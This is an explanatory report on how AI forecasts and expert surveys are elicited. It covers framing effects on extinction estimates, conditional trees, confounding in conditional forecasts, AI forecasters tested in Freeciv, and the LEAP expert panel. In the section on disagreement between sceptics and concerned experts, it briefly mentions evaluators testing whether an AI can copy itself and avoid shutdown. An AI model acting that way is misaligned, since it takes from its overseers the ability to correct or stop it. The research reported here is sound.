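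Alexander suggests that people asked about an unfamiliar milestone tend to choose a number of years away that sounds reasonable. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median milestone's expected date moved three years later. It would not have moved if experts had held fixed views and learned nothing new, and it would have moved six years if they had always given the same number of years. The habit caused little error in 2016, when "a few years away" was about right for the easier milestones. In 2022 the same answer was wrong for tasks that ChatGPT could do three months later.

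A forecaster who answers in this way has no settled distribution over dates. They give whatever year or probability sounds reasonable, depending on which the question asks for, so the two answers may not match.

The version of the question also affects how much the field seems to have changed its mind. AI Impacts reported that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, only 14 months apart, the expected date of human-level performance moved one to five decades earlier, depending on the question.

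### Four questions about extinction

AI Impacts also varied how it asked about catastrophe. Every respondent divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of advanced AI, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each then answered one of three further versions of the question, chosen at random.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Median, 2023 |
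|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, the lowest of the five levels | 5% |
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |

The median for the "extremely bad" level was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2% from a 2019 survey of 296 machine-learning researchers.

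The answers to the four questions were similar, and Grace regards this as evidence that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% or more. But the answers are not very consistent. The question about losing control of AI had a median of 10%, against 5% for the general question about AI advances, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so should not get the higher probability. A specific story can seem more likely than a general one because it is easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit did not change the median, perhaps because respondents thought nearly all the danger lay within that period, or because they used 5% to mean "unlikely but serious".

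Grace also acknowledges that "extremely bad" and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" include outcomes other than extinction, and that respondents may have had those in mind. A newspaper that reports these figures as the chance of human extinction is therefore likely to overstate how probable researchers think extinction is.

Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median answer to the extinction questions was also 5%. This is evidence against the worry that the result was skewed because people already alarmed about AI were more likely to fill in the survey.

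### Percentages and odds

All four questions asked for a percentage, but the Forecasting Research Institute has also tested another form of answer. Alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risk, it surveyed 912 people whom Williams describes as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI by then.

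The institute then asked people from the same sample again, using a different form of question. It showed them ten events with known odds, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The institute's report gives the new medians as 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

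The estimate for extinction fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. In a world of eight billion people, that is a drop from 400 million expected deaths to about 530. Almost any precaution would be worth taking at the higher estimate, but few expensive ones would be at the lower.

AI's share of the total risk changed much less, from two-fifths in the first survey to half in the second. This comparison is rough because the medians may come from different people, but it suggests that the public had a view about the relative size of the risks and hardly any view about their absolute size.

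The institute changed the format of the answer and the examples at once, so its survey cannot show how much each contributed. The examples did have some effect. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a follow-up in which the team removed the example with the lowest odds. Several people then chose the lowest remaining example. They may have believed that number, or they may have used it to mean "as low as possible".

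Percentages can have a similar effect in the other direction. Karger recounts that a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. She said that she had to be an optimist, and when he asked whether that meant zero, she suggested about 15%. That looks low on a scale from 0 to 100, but it is a higher chance of extinction than the median in any of the surveys above.

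### Whether the result undermines the expert figures

Grace considers whether AI researchers who say 5% really mean something like one in a million. She argues that someone with a tiny probability in mind, who felt obliged to give a whole number, would have written 0% or 1%. She adds that many researchers gave much more than 5%, and it would be odd if all those answers were mistaken too. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. As far as she knows, nobody has observed the effect of the odds format more than once.

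The argument about whole numbers is the weakest of these. People in the institute's public sample did answer 5% and then, on another form, 1 in 15 million. But they probably had no number in mind until they saw the question, rather than a tiny number that they rounded up. If so, the form of the question partly produced both answers.

Grace's point about respondents who had thought hard is better evidence, because people with considered views should depend less on the scale they are shown. It is not conclusive, because people who worry about AI are also more likely to have thought about it. A direct test would give AI researchers or superforecasters both forms of the question. According to Karger, the institute had not done this by September 2024.

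There is no more reason to trust the low answers than the high ones. A list of ten rare events reminds people how small probabilities can be, which may correct a real mistake, but it also shows them which numbers the researchers consider normal. The survey can't separate these two effects, because no one would be left to confirm a "yes" on extinction by 2100.

Some rare events have known frequencies, so researchers can use them to test which form of a question gives more accurate answers. They can ask one group for the yearly chance that an American dies of a bee sting as a percentage and another group for it as 1 in X, then compare the answers with death records. Karger said that a team led by Pavel Atanasov was running an experiment of this kind on low and moderate probabilities. He said some forms had given more accurate answers than others, but the experiment had only a few hundred participants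 so far and he did not know whether the result would hold. Even if one form proves more accurate for events like bee-sting deaths, it may not be more accurate for events that have never happened.

### Asking for a whole distribution

In 2010 the psychologists Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge tested a way to get a full probability distribution from people without statistical training. They divided all the possible answers into intervals and asked for a probability for each, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. A person predicting a percentage might give a probability of 8% to 41–50, 23% to 51–60, 48% to 61–70 and 21% to 71–80.

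The usual alternative is to ask for a 90% confidence interval, a range the person is 90% sure contains the right answer. People make these ranges too narrow, so the right answer falls outside them much more than one time in ten. Haran and colleagues found that the 90% ranges implied by the distributions were wider and contained the right answer more often. They concluded that the method reduced and sometimes eliminated overconfidence, perhaps because it forced people to consider outcomes they would otherwise have ignored.

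Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected another explanation, that people who see ten sliders may feel they ought to move all of them. If the person in the example added 2% to each of the six empty intervals, her original four would hold only 88%, and her 90% range would have to extend beyond them. Her forecast would look less confident even though she was as sure as before.

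To avoid this, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In their second study, participants predicted how many points a team would score in each of two American football games to be played within two days. A random third then put probabilities on eight ranges of points, another third gave a 90% interval, and the rest did neither. Everyone then rated their confidence that the prediction was within five points of the result and estimated the chance that it was. They also chose between a sure 20 cents and a bet that would pay 40 cents if they were right, which pays more on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

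Hu and Simmons expected to confirm the earlier finding. Across ten preregistered studies, building a distribution sometimes made no difference and usually made people more confident. This held whether participants made their best guess before or after building the distribution, and for predictions about other people's preferences as well as sport. Three attempts to make the exercise lower people's confidence had no effect or backfired. The last two studies suggested that confidence rose because people put most of the probability near their first guess and became more convinced by it.

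The second study also cast doubt on interval width as a measure of confidence. Among the 583 football fans whose answers Hu and Simmons analysed, willingness to bet had a correlation of 0.28 with the two direct measures of confidence. Its correlation with interval width was −0.05 for people who gave the interval directly and −0.11 for people who built a distribution, so people with narrow intervals were hardly more willing to bet on their predictions.

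These results weaken the case for using distributions to make forecasters less confident. They matter less to the main reason for using distributions, which is to learn how large an outcome might be, because Hu and Simmons measured confidence in a best guess and did not test whether the probabilities in the outer intervals were too high or too low. Their participants were paid volunteers making quick predictions, while forecasters on Metaculus draw curves regularly and see their scores.

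### Whether distributions are harder to elicit

Forecasters have more chances to make mistakes when they give a distribution. They sometimes contradict themselves, for example by giving a later date for a 25% chance than for a 50% chance. A platform can detect that error and send the answer back, which it cannot do with a single yes/no probability. The AI Impacts surveys, however, found contradictions between groups of respondents. Each person's answers could be consistent, so checking individual curves would not catch these contradictions.

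The question writer must also choose the intervals, and the choice can affect the answer. Suppose the labour ministry asks how many people AI will put out of work and includes an interval for "more than a million". One forecaster thinks the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 but enters 2% on a slider. If support costs €10,000 a person, a million claims would cost €10 billion, so the extra 1.9 percentage points add at least €190 million to the expected bill. If the ministry only needs the level that claims have a 20% chance of exceeding, as in the earlier example, the same mistake hardly matters.

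Yes/no questions about the far end of a distribution share this difficulty. Asking whether more than a million people will lose their jobs requires the same small probability, only without sliders, and the extinction surveys show how much answers to yes/no questions can shift. The middle of a distribution seems no harder to elicit than a yes/no probability of similar size, though none of these experiments directly compared the accuracy of the two.

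A survey team can at least test how much its choice of intervals affects the answers. It could give half of the respondents a top interval of "more than a million" and the other half two intervals, "one to two million" and "more than two million". If the second group puts noticeably more probability above a million, some of that probability comes from how the questionnaire divides the range.

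## Tests of conditional questions and the problem of cause

A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens. Decision-makers can use such forecasts to learn which early events should change their view of a distant risk, or to compare the likely results of their options. Researchers have tried the first use on AI risk with small groups of forecasters. The second use is harder, because a forecaster can correctly answer "if X happens, how likely is Y?" without knowing whether X causes Y.

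### What the answer to a question is worth

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of some AI disaster at 5%. She thinks a certain warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing by 2030 and that, if it did, the risk would be 20%. These numbers also determine the risk if the sign does not appear. The two risks, weighted by their chances, have to average 5%, so

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × (risk without the sign) = 5%,

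and the risk without the sign is 3.3%. Her estimate has a 10% chance of rising by 15 percentage points and a 90% chance of falling by 1.7. The average change, ignoring its direction, is 3 percentage points.

That is one measure of the value of information, which is how much someone expects an answer to change a belief or a decision. A more alarming sign can have less value if it is unlikely to appear. A sign that would raise her estimate of the risk to 90%, but has only a 0.1% chance of appearing, would change that estimate by 0.17 percentage points on average.

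The same arithmetic exposes contradictory answers. If she had said that the first sign would raise the risk to 60%, the chance of both the sign and the disaster would be 6%, more than the 5% she gave for the disaster.

A change in belief is useful only to someone who would act on it. Suppose a disaster would cost a company €100 million, protection costs €10 million, and the company can wait to see whether the sign appears. Without that information, it should not protect, and its expected loss is €5 million. If it protects only when the sign appears, its expected cost is €4 million, so the information is worth €1 million. A company that could protect for €1 million should do so either way, and one that would have to pay €30 million should never do so. The information is worth nothing to either of them, even though it changes their estimates just as much.

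### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and looked for questions with a high value of information about AI risk. The team interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as the population falling below 5,000. Interviewees then named events that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot, usually one for each of three dates before 2100. The team began with 2030, 2050 and 2070, but soon asked interviewees to propose their own years, because the fixed ones did not suit people who expected rapid AI progress. The events form a tree that branches on whether each one happens.

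The team turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each question that remained after the team shortened the list. In the end, the superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Experts who were worried about AI answered some of the questions in a smaller survey.

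McCaslin and colleagues measured a question's value of information by how much learning its answer would improve a forecaster's expected logarithmic score on the extinction question. They reported this as a percentage of the improvement from learning whether extinction happens. The warning sign in the example above would get 8.5%. The percentage lets readers compare people with very different starting points, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would change that estimate by at most 0.2 percentage points on average, whatever they learn.

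| Question | Origin | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the global response does little to reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections or free movement by 2030 | Interviews | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| No AGI with good signs of alignment (pursuing the goals people intend) by 2070 | Interviews | 0.4% | 14.7% |
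| AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet before 2030 | Platforms | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Machine intelligence matches human intelligence before 2040 | Platforms | 0.1% | 4.2% |

Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

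The two platform questions in the table are typical AI milestones, and their answers would give the superforecasters almost no evidence about extinction. The 2040 question was much more informative to the experts, though only four of them answered it. A question's value depends on what the person already believes, so no single ranking of questions suits everyone.

One superforecaster produced most of the result in the second row. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, an answer worth 25% of the maximum. The other seven superforecasters' answers averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. Without the first person's answer, the ninefold advantage would be about sixfold.

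The comparison is also biased towards the interview questions. The team chose most of them because they had done well in an earlier round of ratings, partly by the same superforecasters, but chose the platform questions by popularity. As a check, it included two interview questions picked at random from those that had done badly. They scored 0.02% and 0.26%, while the best platform question scored 0.28%. Much of the advantage may therefore come from screening, which a platform could do with its own questions.

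McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how accurate conditional forecasts are. Their forecasters often began with contradictory answers, like the 60% above, and were asked to revise them. When the 2030 questions resolve, the team could ask the same people for new estimates and see whether their estimates change as much as they had predicted.

Seven of the superforecasters also considered all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to four leading questions. The group's estimate of the extinction risk would be 10.7 times its current level if all four bad events happened and 0.3 times if none did. Two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their estimates since the first survey several months earlier, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. It is impossible to tell from the study whether the news or the exercise itself changed their minds.

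### Two groups that disagreed about AI risk

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute also used conditional questions to look for the source of disagreement about that risk. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, debated and searched for "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

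The two groups' median estimates began at 0.10% and 25% and ended at 0.12% and 20%. Participants could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap. Learning the answer to one of the best cruxes resolving by 2030 would be expected to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly 1 percentage point out of 20. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if one question could settle most of a dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

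One strong crux was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar evaluator would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities, which are common subjects of forecasting questions, did not seem to be strong cruxes.

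The groups nearly agreed about the main milestone. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But their estimates of the risk by that date differed by a factor of more than 150. They disagreed about what would happen after the milestone, and how fast. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Their estimates were much closer for a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, to which the concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%.

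Both projects measure how much beliefs change about one yes/no catastrophe, and leave out the size of the outcome and the harm it would do to anyone. In the trees study, a disaster that killed six billion people would count as "no extinction". The logarithmic score is also an average over users with every cost-loss ratio, so a question could rate highly and still change no decision for a particular government. A labour ministry choosing the size of a support fund would want an early question whose answer changes how many job losses it should prepare for. Interviews might well produce such questions, but these projects did not look for them.

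### Why "if" does not mean "because"

The links in a conditional tree can be causal, but McCaslin and colleagues did not require them to be or ask interviewees whether they were. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary of the study, a reader asked why experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot as without one. A warning shot is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it could also reduce the risk by frightening governments into action. The experts' estimates combine both effects. They are suitable for someone watching for signs of danger, but would mislead someone deciding whether to stage a frightening demonstration, because it would cause alarm without being new evidence of danger.

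FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives a more extreme example. The company asked Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic, for the chance of an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion, with and without a US law pausing the training of the most advanced AI systems before the end of 2026. Its answers were about 62% if such a law passed and 8% if it did not. If these answers described cause and effect, a pause would make a disaster nearly eight times as likely.

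The model's explanation was different. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that Congress would pass it only after some shock, which would itself make a costly disaster likely. The shock is a confounder, something that affects both the condition and the outcome. A confounder can hide a policy's benefit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 100,000 possible futures, and a shock occurs in 2,000 of them.

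| | Futures | Chance of disaster | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, pause | 1,200 | 75% | 900 |
| Shock, no pause | 800 | 90% | 720 |
| No shock, pause | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| No shock, no pause | 97,700 | 7% | 6,839 |

A pause lowers the risk of disaster whether or not there is a shock. But disaster occurs in 915 of the 1,500 futures with a pause (61%) and in 7,559 of the 98,500 without one (8%). A forecaster who gave those two percentages would be correct. The pause looks dangerous because 80% of the futures with a pause also have a shock.

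To find the effect of the pause, a policymaker needs to weight the two kinds of future by how common they are overall. With a pause, the risk is 0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.4%. Without one, it is 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 7% = 8.7%. In general, if S stands for the confounder, the conditional and causal forecasts are

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, S) × P(S | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, S) × P(S),

where do(X) means that someone brings X about from outside, and the sum runs over every value of S. The formulas differ only in the last term. In the first, X is evidence about S, and in the second it is not.

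The labour ministry would have the same problem if it asked for expected job losses "if the government opens a support fund" and "if it does not". Governments tend to open such funds when they expect layoffs, so expected losses might be higher with a fund even if the fund helps. The Metaculus question about employment if AI progress stagnates could have this problem too. A recession could reduce AI investment and destroy jobs, and the gap between the question's answer and the ordinary forecast would then understate how many jobs AI progress eliminates.

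### Decision forecasts

FutureSearch sells AI forecasts, and the pause example comes from its announcement of a product called "decision forecasts". These are meant to give the effect of a choice, provided that a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision will come soon, and it is hard to reverse. FutureSearch argues that if any of these conditions fails, the forecaster starts to reason about how the world came to make the decision, or how it might change before or after, instead of what the decision would do.

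The context requirement probably matters more than the company acknowledges. If the forecaster knows everything that the decider knows, it learns nothing new about the world from the choice, and this source of confounding disappears. The rest of the company's method is a set of instructions for the AI forecaster, which imagines advising the decider in person, forecasts the outcome of each option separately, and counts all the consequences, including how other people react. The user has to specify which effect is of interest. For example, a public grant may attract other donors, while an anonymous one would not.

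A case study, *using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, applied the method to 18 AI safety projects seeking money on 31 July 2026. For each project, the AI forecast an outcome if the user gave nothing, part of the funding target or all of it. The $0 forecast is the baseline, which allows for other donors stepping in. The estimated effect of a gift is the difference between its forecast and this baseline. The study left out projects whose aims did not fit the chosen outcome, such as community spaces and awareness campaigns.

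Grants fit the four assumptions unusually well. A pause passed by Congress does not fit them well, because hundreds of people decide and a later vote could reverse it. FutureSearch admits it has not fixed that example. The ministry's fund is in between, because one minister may decide this year with full access to the files, but a successor could close the fund.

There is little evidence that decision forecasts are accurate. The company's published track record covers its underlying forecaster, and the company bases its claim that the new forecasts match good human advice on reading the AI's reasoning. Once a grant has been made, nobody can check a forecast of what would have happened without it.

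### AI forecasters and many branches

According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions but still find conditional questions harder. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because it did not fully grasp the idea of a conditional question. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement. They think AI still trails top superforecasters on such questions, but would not guess whether it is ahead of the average smart person. They expect results from a new benchmark within a few months.

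Cheap AI forecasts could also help with causal questions. A causal forecast combines conditional ones, as the pause example shows, and a forecaster can account for more confounders by adding rows to the table. Ten yes/no variables produce 1,024 combinations. At 20 minutes each, a human would need about 340 hours to go through them, whereas with an AI forecaster the larger table would only cost somewhat more. Even four variables, or 16 combinations, were enough work that the trees project did not ask its experts to go through them. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, but that no studies have tested how well it works.

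Prediction markets are poorly suited to doing the same. They have to refund bets if the condition is not met, and they can pay out only on events that people can observe. Few people trade in even a single conditional market, and almost nobody would trade in a thousand of them.

Adding branches also gives forecasts more ways to be inconsistent. AI models that answer related questions separately often give probabilities that cannot all be true, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) proposes a way to make such forecasts agree without making them less accurate. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures inconsistency in forecasts about share prices by the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's stated probabilities. Models differed more on this measure than in accuracy. Because the test does not need outcomes, it is useful for branches that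 will never happen.

But a set of forecasts can be consistent and still wrong. If the user leaves out an important confounder, adding branches for other variables will not reveal it. Branching on the wrong variable also distorts the estimate. If a pause would drive AI companies abroad, comparing only futures in which they stay leaves out one of the pause's effects. The branches should therefore describe things settled before the decision.

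### Testing causal forecasts in a game

Only one branch of a conditional question happens in the real world. Researchers have worked around this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game modelled on the Civilization series, where they can load a saved game, change one thing and play on. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave AI models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns. In a pilot, they changed one civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold, told the models about the change, and compared the models' forecasts with what happened in the altered game.

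All nine models did slightly better on both changes than if they had kept their original forecasts. Lee and colleagues call this a demonstration of the method, since it covers only two changes. They also found that the ranking of models depended on whether the questions were yes/no or numeric. GPT-5.1 had the best average Brier score on the yes/no questions, and o3 had the best CRPS on the numeric ones. On numeric questions about a civilization's treasury, the models badly underestimated the chance of losses. At the longest ranges, about half the treasuries ended below a level that the models had given them only a 10% chance of falling below.

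In a larger test, *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 475 games and 11 kinds of change, including edits to a civilization's money, cities, personality and attitudes to its neighbours. They replayed each saved game with the change, without it, and with a "placebo" edit that should make almost no difference. Eleven AI models, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, forecast the results.

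Most of the models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but nearly all predicted its size less accurately than always guessing "no effect" would. On a scale where 1 is a perfect estimate of the size and 0 is the score for always guessing "no effect", Opus 5 did best at −0.08. Sol scored −0.60, so its errors were roughly 1.6 times as large as the effects. Chance events in the game are only part of the reason, since a forecaster who knew all the rules and the game's hidden state could reach 0.39. Sol reached 0.13 when Li and colleagues gave it a manual of the rules and of patterns from other games.

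The models mostly overreacted. They changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo edit as after a real one. When they got the direction of an effect right, between 17% and 35% of their estimates were more than twice the true effect. Shrinking every forecast would not help, because other estimates were too small. If the same weakness applies outside the game, an AI forecaster might tell a ministry correctly that retraining would reduce unemployment, but its estimate of the size of the reduction would be a poor basis for a budget.

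It may not apply, because Freeciv is far simpler than an economy and its built-in opponents follow fixed rules. Still, the models' overall scores on the game matched their rankings on real-world forecasting benchmarks fairly well, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.95, though each comparison covered only four to six models.

Li and colleagues also had models advise an AI player on its plans in 36 games. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored better than Opus 5 or Sol on ordinary forecasts, but with its advice the player did slightly worse, by 0.66 points, than when it reviewed its own plan. Advice from Sol and Opus 5 raised the player's score by 1.40 and 1.28 points. In one game, the player had read a conditional probability of losing a city as a certainty. Opus 5 corrected the mistake and told the player to spend its remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities.

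## What expert surveys on AI ask and what their answers support

Two recent surveys ask experts for dates, quantities and conditional forecasts as well as yes/no probabilities. One is the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, which supplied the AGI and release-restriction forecasts described earlier. In the other, economists forecast growth and employment under three speeds of AI progress. They disagreed far more about how AI would affect the economy than about how fast it would improve, so agreeing on a date for AGI would not resolve most of their disagreement about growth and jobs.

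### Who answers the monthly panel

The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it monthly for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts of the kind policymakers tend to consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Most earlier surveys drew only on people who had published at AI conferences.

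About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's main lists took part. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to make the respondents resemble the people they set out to sample, and their main conclusions did not change. Reweighting cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as an unusual interest in forecasting AI.

Panelists see background data and the resolution criteria for each question, and their pay depends partly on their accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Sarma and colleagues think the panel may help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify who responds best to new evidence, because the same people answer repeatedly.

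LEAP uses several kinds of question. For many quantities, each panelist gives a median, a low value that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. In the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and gave a low value of 9%. Someone planning workplace training can infer that a typical expert sees a 75% chance that the share will at least double.

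Other questions ask for a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts of when three companies with five or fewer employees will each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

The panel also answers yes/no questions, such as whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave this a 62% chance. The answer would be yes whether the event killed 50 people or a million. The same survey asked experts to forecast annual cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were about $21 billion in 2025. They expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in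 the rapid case. A bank deciding how much protection to buy could use those dollar figures directly, but could do little with the 62%.

The institute usually summarizes a group's answers with the median. It uses averages when probabilities have to add up to 100%, because medians often don't. Suppose three panelists assign probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid progress. The first gives 80%, 15% and 5%, the second gives 20%, 70% and 10%, and the third gives 10%, 30% and 60%. The medians are 20%, 30% and 10%, which add up to only 60%. The averages are about 37%, 38% and 25%.

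Neither summary shows how much the experts differ. Murphy and colleagues therefore also build a pooled distribution, which shows the outcomes you would get by picking an expert at random and then drawing an outcome from that expert's forecast. Across the questions that allowed this, 49% of the variation came from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from differences between experts.

### Social impact and AGI

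Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP repeated a first-survey question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists spread their probability over Nate Silver's ten-level scale, whose examples include credit cards at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts on average put 35% on Level 8, 24% on Level 9 and 11% on Level 10. The remaining 30% went to Level 7 and below. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

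Separate probabilities for different levels of impact are more useful to a planner than a yes/no question about whether AI will matter as much as electricity. That question would have produced only a 70% figure, without showing the 11% chance of something comparable to the rise of humans.

But the levels are ranked without units, so a planner has to decide how much worse or better each level is than the one below. If a government assumes that adapting to AI would cost €1 billion at Level 7 or below and ten times as much at each further level, the experts' probabilities give an expected cost of about €138 billion, 80% of it from Level 10. If the cost only doubles at each level above 7, the expected cost is €2.8 billion, less than a third of it from Level 10. The survey gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

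The institute tracks changes in opinion by averaging the levels, which treats every step on the scale as equal. Moving ten percentage points from Level 7 to Level 8 raises the average by 0.1, and so does moving them from Level 9 to Level 10, though a government preparing for extreme outcomes would care much more about the second shift. Among panelists who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The direction of change is clearer than its size. The share of these experts who thought Level 8 was the most likely outcome also rose, from 38% to 53%.

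The scale also doesn't measure whether the effects are good or bad, who feels them, or whether they arrive gradually or all at once. A labour ministry that accepted all these probabilities would therefore still have no estimate of job losses.

The AGI question gives a distribution of dates. The median expert saw an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, a median arrival year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. That leaves out the 20% chance that it does not arrive this century. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (The calculation treats the medians as if one person had given them all.)

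Someone who needs 15 years to prepare for AGI could use this curve to decide when to start, but not how much to prepare.

### When a share of votes became a probability

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panelists would, at that point, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The answers for rapid progress averaged 23%. Murphy and colleagues initially reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the mistake, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked out its consequences.

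An example with titotal's numbers shows why the share and the probability differ. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. If it does happen, she expects 90% of her colleagues to say so. If it doesn't, she expects 20% of them to call the progress rapid anyway. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

Reporting her answer as a probability would overstate her belief by 13 percentage points. A panelist who had the same opinion of their colleagues but answered 23% would have to think that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance, so the overstatement would be about 19 points. A panelist's answer is sure to match their own probability only if they expect every colleague to judge correctly.

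The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the panelist should report the average share, 36%. If LEAP used absolute error, she should report 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case. Few people would work this out while filling in a questionnaire, especially when the question and its scenarios take up three and a half pages. One superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question. Since nobody knows how many others did, the 23% is hard to interpret even as a share.

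The institute corrected the paper, which now reports that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about the panel's vote, saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the error had little effect on the paper's five main findings, since several pieces of evidence support each one. titotal accepted much of this but would also have asked panelists for their own probability of rapid progress, which researchers could not score but which most readers want to know.

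Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and some forecasters expect reliable household robots only after 2030. A panelist who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes still has to choose "slow", so the answers cannot show how likely AI is to fall short of all three scenarios.

### Growth and jobs in three scenarios

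In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues used similar scenarios but asked for probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and they paid the experts $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it. The economists who completed it were younger, less cited and more often based in Europe than those on the invitation lists, but reweighting for experience and location made little difference to the main results.

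Participants gave an overall forecast of each quantity, then forecast it again for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, and participants had to judge how quickly businesses would adopt it.

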